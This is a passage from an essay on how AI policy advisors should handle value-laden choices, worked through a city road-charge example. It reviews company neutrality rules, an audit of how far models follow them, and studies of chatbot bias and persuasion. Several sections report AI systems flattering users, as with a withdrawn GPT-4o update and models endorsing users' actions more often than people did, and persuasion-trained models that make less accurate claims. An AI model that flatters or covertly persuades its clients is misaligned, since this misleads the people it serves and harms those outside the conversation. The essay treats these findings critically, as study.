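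Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees do better where experts agree but add bias where they don't. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models just substituted their own opinions for the voters'. This would have produced the same pattern, because every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five expert topics. Separating the two explanations would require topics on which a model's default is wrong. The study also used models that are now old and invented voters, who couldn't be asked whether the trustee had served them well.

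Under either explanation, a city should be wary of an advisor that acts as a trustee. Trustee votes moved toward the default much more for low-income voters than for high-income ones, so such an advisor would most often replace the stated views of people like A. The advisor can use its own judgment on whether X would cut traffic, because evidence can prove that judgment wrong. If the council wants the advisor's opinion on whether A should bear the loss, the advisor should label the answer as an opinion and name the value behind it.

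### What the current rules say

Companies that make AI advisors have published rules on political questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says Claude's answers should help people "reach their own conclusions rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "objective by default, with the user in control", and says it should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge anyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, adds that only an explicit instruction can override this default.

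Both rules forbid an advisor from quietly pushing the council toward Y. OpenAI's rule is clearer about what the client may change, so a councillor could tell ChatGPT to argue for X or to apply a particular η. Neither rule settles whether the model should name a design when a client asks for one, but a conditional recommendation would comply with both.

Models don't always follow their makers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using each company's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 percent of the time, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better, but a city should test the one it uses.

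In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work, so the order covers only federal purchases. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

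Federal guidance quoted in Andrew Hall's *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A recommendation based on the client's stated values would meet this condition because the client prompted it. An advisor's own judgment could also meet it if the client can see the judgment. But the restriction covers only judgments built in intentionally, and a model can pick up a preference for Y in training without anyone intending it.

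### Raising a harm the client didn't ask about

OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break OpenAI's rules if it began by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

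Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a somewhat more active advisor. Forethought, a research group, drafted text that AI companies could add to their rules, and calls its conclusions very tentative. The advisor may raise a harm or benefit to society that the client hasn't mentioned, if it does so openly and doesn't push. It should then help with what the client decides, even if it disagrees, unless helping would break its rules against causing harm.

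One of Forethought's examples is a legislative aide choosing two or three health bills for a senator to prioritize. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. In the model answer, the advisor first picks bills that fit those criteria. It then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that is not a political winner but could matter enormously. It doesn't present this bill as meeting the senator's criteria, and it then returns to the aide's question. When Forethought tried its scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a couple of the models mentioned the pandemic bill, but only in passing.

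The two companies' rules and Forethought's draft conflict less than they seem to. If an official asks for a plan to introduce X, the advisor can provide it and add that A would lose $200 a year and B would lose $100. The advisor can say this without demanding an ethical justification, and leaving it out could hide a relevant fact.

A weakness of Forethought's draft, however, is that it tells the advisor to hold back a comment the client would probably find preachy or irrelevant. That is reasonable for a remark about career choices, but an official who is impatient to announce X may be the client who most needs to hear about A and is least willing to. The advisor can adjust how much it says about fairness to suit the client's mood, but it should mention the $200 regardless.

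### Telling each side it is right

A chatbot can tell supporters of X and supporters of Y that each has the better case, in thousands of private conversations. A human adviser who did this would soon be found out, because the supporters would talk to each other. Andrew Hall recounts that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and soon withdrew it because it made the model too agreeable. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* describes a voter who suspected his chatbot of telling him what he wanted to hear and began instructing it to advise him as a neutral third party.

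Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better. A councillor who is flattered in the same way could arrive at the meeting more certain of X and less willing to listen to A.

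But people may not want this when they think about it. In a survey by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. The PARETO study similarly found that both sides mildly approved of balanced answers.

Following a client's values can look like flattery, because both lead an advisor to give different clients different recommendations. An official can tell them apart by asking for advice twice, once as a supporter of X and once as a supporter of Y. The recommendation may change, but the advisor should describe the same effects on the five households both times. If it calls A's loss "a modest adjustment" only when a supporter of X asks, it is flattering its client.

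### Persuading the client

An advisor can also change the client's mind. In a 2025 experiment led by Jillian Fisher, Americans discussed political choices with chatbots that had a partisan slant, and in one task they divided a city's budget between public services. Participants' decisions moved toward the chatbot's side even when the participants belonged to the other party. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

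Persuasion is sometimes appropriate. If a councillor shares the mistaken belief that Y hurts poor households, the advisor should try to change her mind, and can legitimately use the table of effects to do so. Persuasion is riskier with value judgments, because no table can show that the advisor has moved her in the wrong direction. She can protect herself by writing down what she thinks A's dollar is worth before the conversation. If her figure has doubled by the end, she should be able to say which argument changed it.

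### The same advice for everyone

A popular model's bias can affect millions of people, far more than the few clients usually affected by a single adviser's bias. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found a clear example during Japan's 2026 election, in which 11 parties competed. They created 36,300 voter profiles and asked five chatbots from three companies which party each voter should choose. Two of the chatbots were the same Grok model with different search settings. Most profiles included an opinion on one issue.

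When the profile included no policy opinions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to name a party more than half the time, and almost every chatbot rarely recommended the Communist Party. Adding a single left-leaning opinion made all five more likely to recommend it. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, although other parties, including Reiwa and the Social Democrats, also opposed the amendment. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, later showed the same pattern.

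Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the chatbots could read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free to all, while Japan's big newspapers block AI companies' software. The models also often labeled the party's pages as news when asked to sort web pages. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The Grok versions cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet when a voter opposed the amendment, their recommendations shifted toward the Communists more than the other models' did. The voters were also invented, and a real person would probably mention more than one issue.

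The same thing could happen with road charges. If a lobby group for X published dozens of free, well-organized pages while the independent studies were behind paywalls, advisors in every city might lean toward X. A city that checked its model against another company's could get the same answer from both, as a Japanese voter would have. The city would learn more by giving one model different documents and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

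Relying on one shared advisor would be a problem even if it had read everything. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* argues that people who all consult the same model take on its moral commitments without choosing them. The essay asks whether a model built to promote long-term well-being should persuade everyone to give up private cars.

Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. Suppose 200 cities plan a road charge, and each has its own adviser with a 10 percent chance of forgetting night-shift drivers. About 20 cities would make the mistake, and they could see what they had missed by looking at the other 180. If all 200 used one AI system with the same 10 percent chance, the expected number of mistakes would still be 20, but there would be a 10 percent chance that every city forgot the drivers, with no other city's plan to show the omission.

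Conditional recommendations reduce the moral part of this problem. If every city received the same paragraph about X and Y, a city that valued A's dollar at $2 could still choose X, and one that valued it at $5 could choose Y. But conditional recommendations do not correct a factual mistake that all the cities share.

### Who is asking

Whether to recommend an option depends largely on whose decision it is. A citizen deciding how to vote on a road charge is entitled to consider their own interests, so the advisor can tell A that Y pays best and tell E that X does. It should also check whether that is what they want to know. E might be willing to give up some of the $900, but only if someone tells them that A would lose $200.

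A legislator with a declared program has made promises, and voters may have chosen her because of them. The advisor can recommend the design that best fits the program and point out where it doesn't fit. If she promised both to maximize the total gain and to protect the poorest households, X breaks the second promise and Y breaks the first. She may decide, as Burke would have, that her own judgment should override a promise. The advisor shouldn't make that decision for her by quietly reinterpreting her promises.

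If an official is bound to serve everyone, however, her private view of what A's dollar is worth has no special authority. The advisor should look for a standard that the elected council or the law has already set. If the city had adopted the British η of 1.3, for example, the advisor could cite that rule and recommend Y over X without conditions. If nobody has set a standard, the official should take the conditional recommendation to the people who can set one.

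The advisor often won't know who is asking. A short question would usually settle this, and if the client doesn't answer, a conditional recommendation is safest because it suits all three.

### Losers outside the conversation

The advisor owes it to A to describe A's loss accurately, even though A isn't its client and will probably never see the advice. This applies even when the client asks only about benefits. The advisor should also pass on A's strongest known objection in terms A would recognize. It can write a speech in favor of X, since councils need someone to argue for their policies. But it shouldn't write that X benefits every household, and it should warn the client if the speech would leave that impression.

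The advisor doesn't owe A a veto or secret help. An advisor that skewed the traffic forecast to protect A would deceive the council, and officials would have good reason to stop trusting its figures, including the ones that showed A's loss.

Sometimes the most useful recommendation is about how to decide. Forethought suggests that when the stakes are unusually high, an advisor should ask whether the client should decide quickly, alone and with the information at hand. For the road charge, the advisor should suggest a wider process if nobody has heard from the households that would lose, if the city couldn't easily reverse the decision, or if the client stands to gain personally. An official who lives in a household like E's shouldn't settle the choice between X and Y by herself.

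The advisor can estimate the cost of consultation. A three-month delay would cost A about $50 if the council eventually chose Y, and would cost the five households about $240 in total if it chose X. The delay is worth it if hearing from night-shift drivers could change the design, but not if the council has already consulted them twice.

The client may also have to decide immediately. In another of Forethought's examples, an executive has to divide computing power between teams at a meeting that is about to start. The advisor first questions the process. When the executive says there is no time to change it, the advisor recommends a division, says which values it relied on, and suggests telling the teams that the process should be reviewed. A council that has to vote tonight could likewise adopt a design for one year, record who is expected to lose, and set a date to hear from them before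 it renews the charge.
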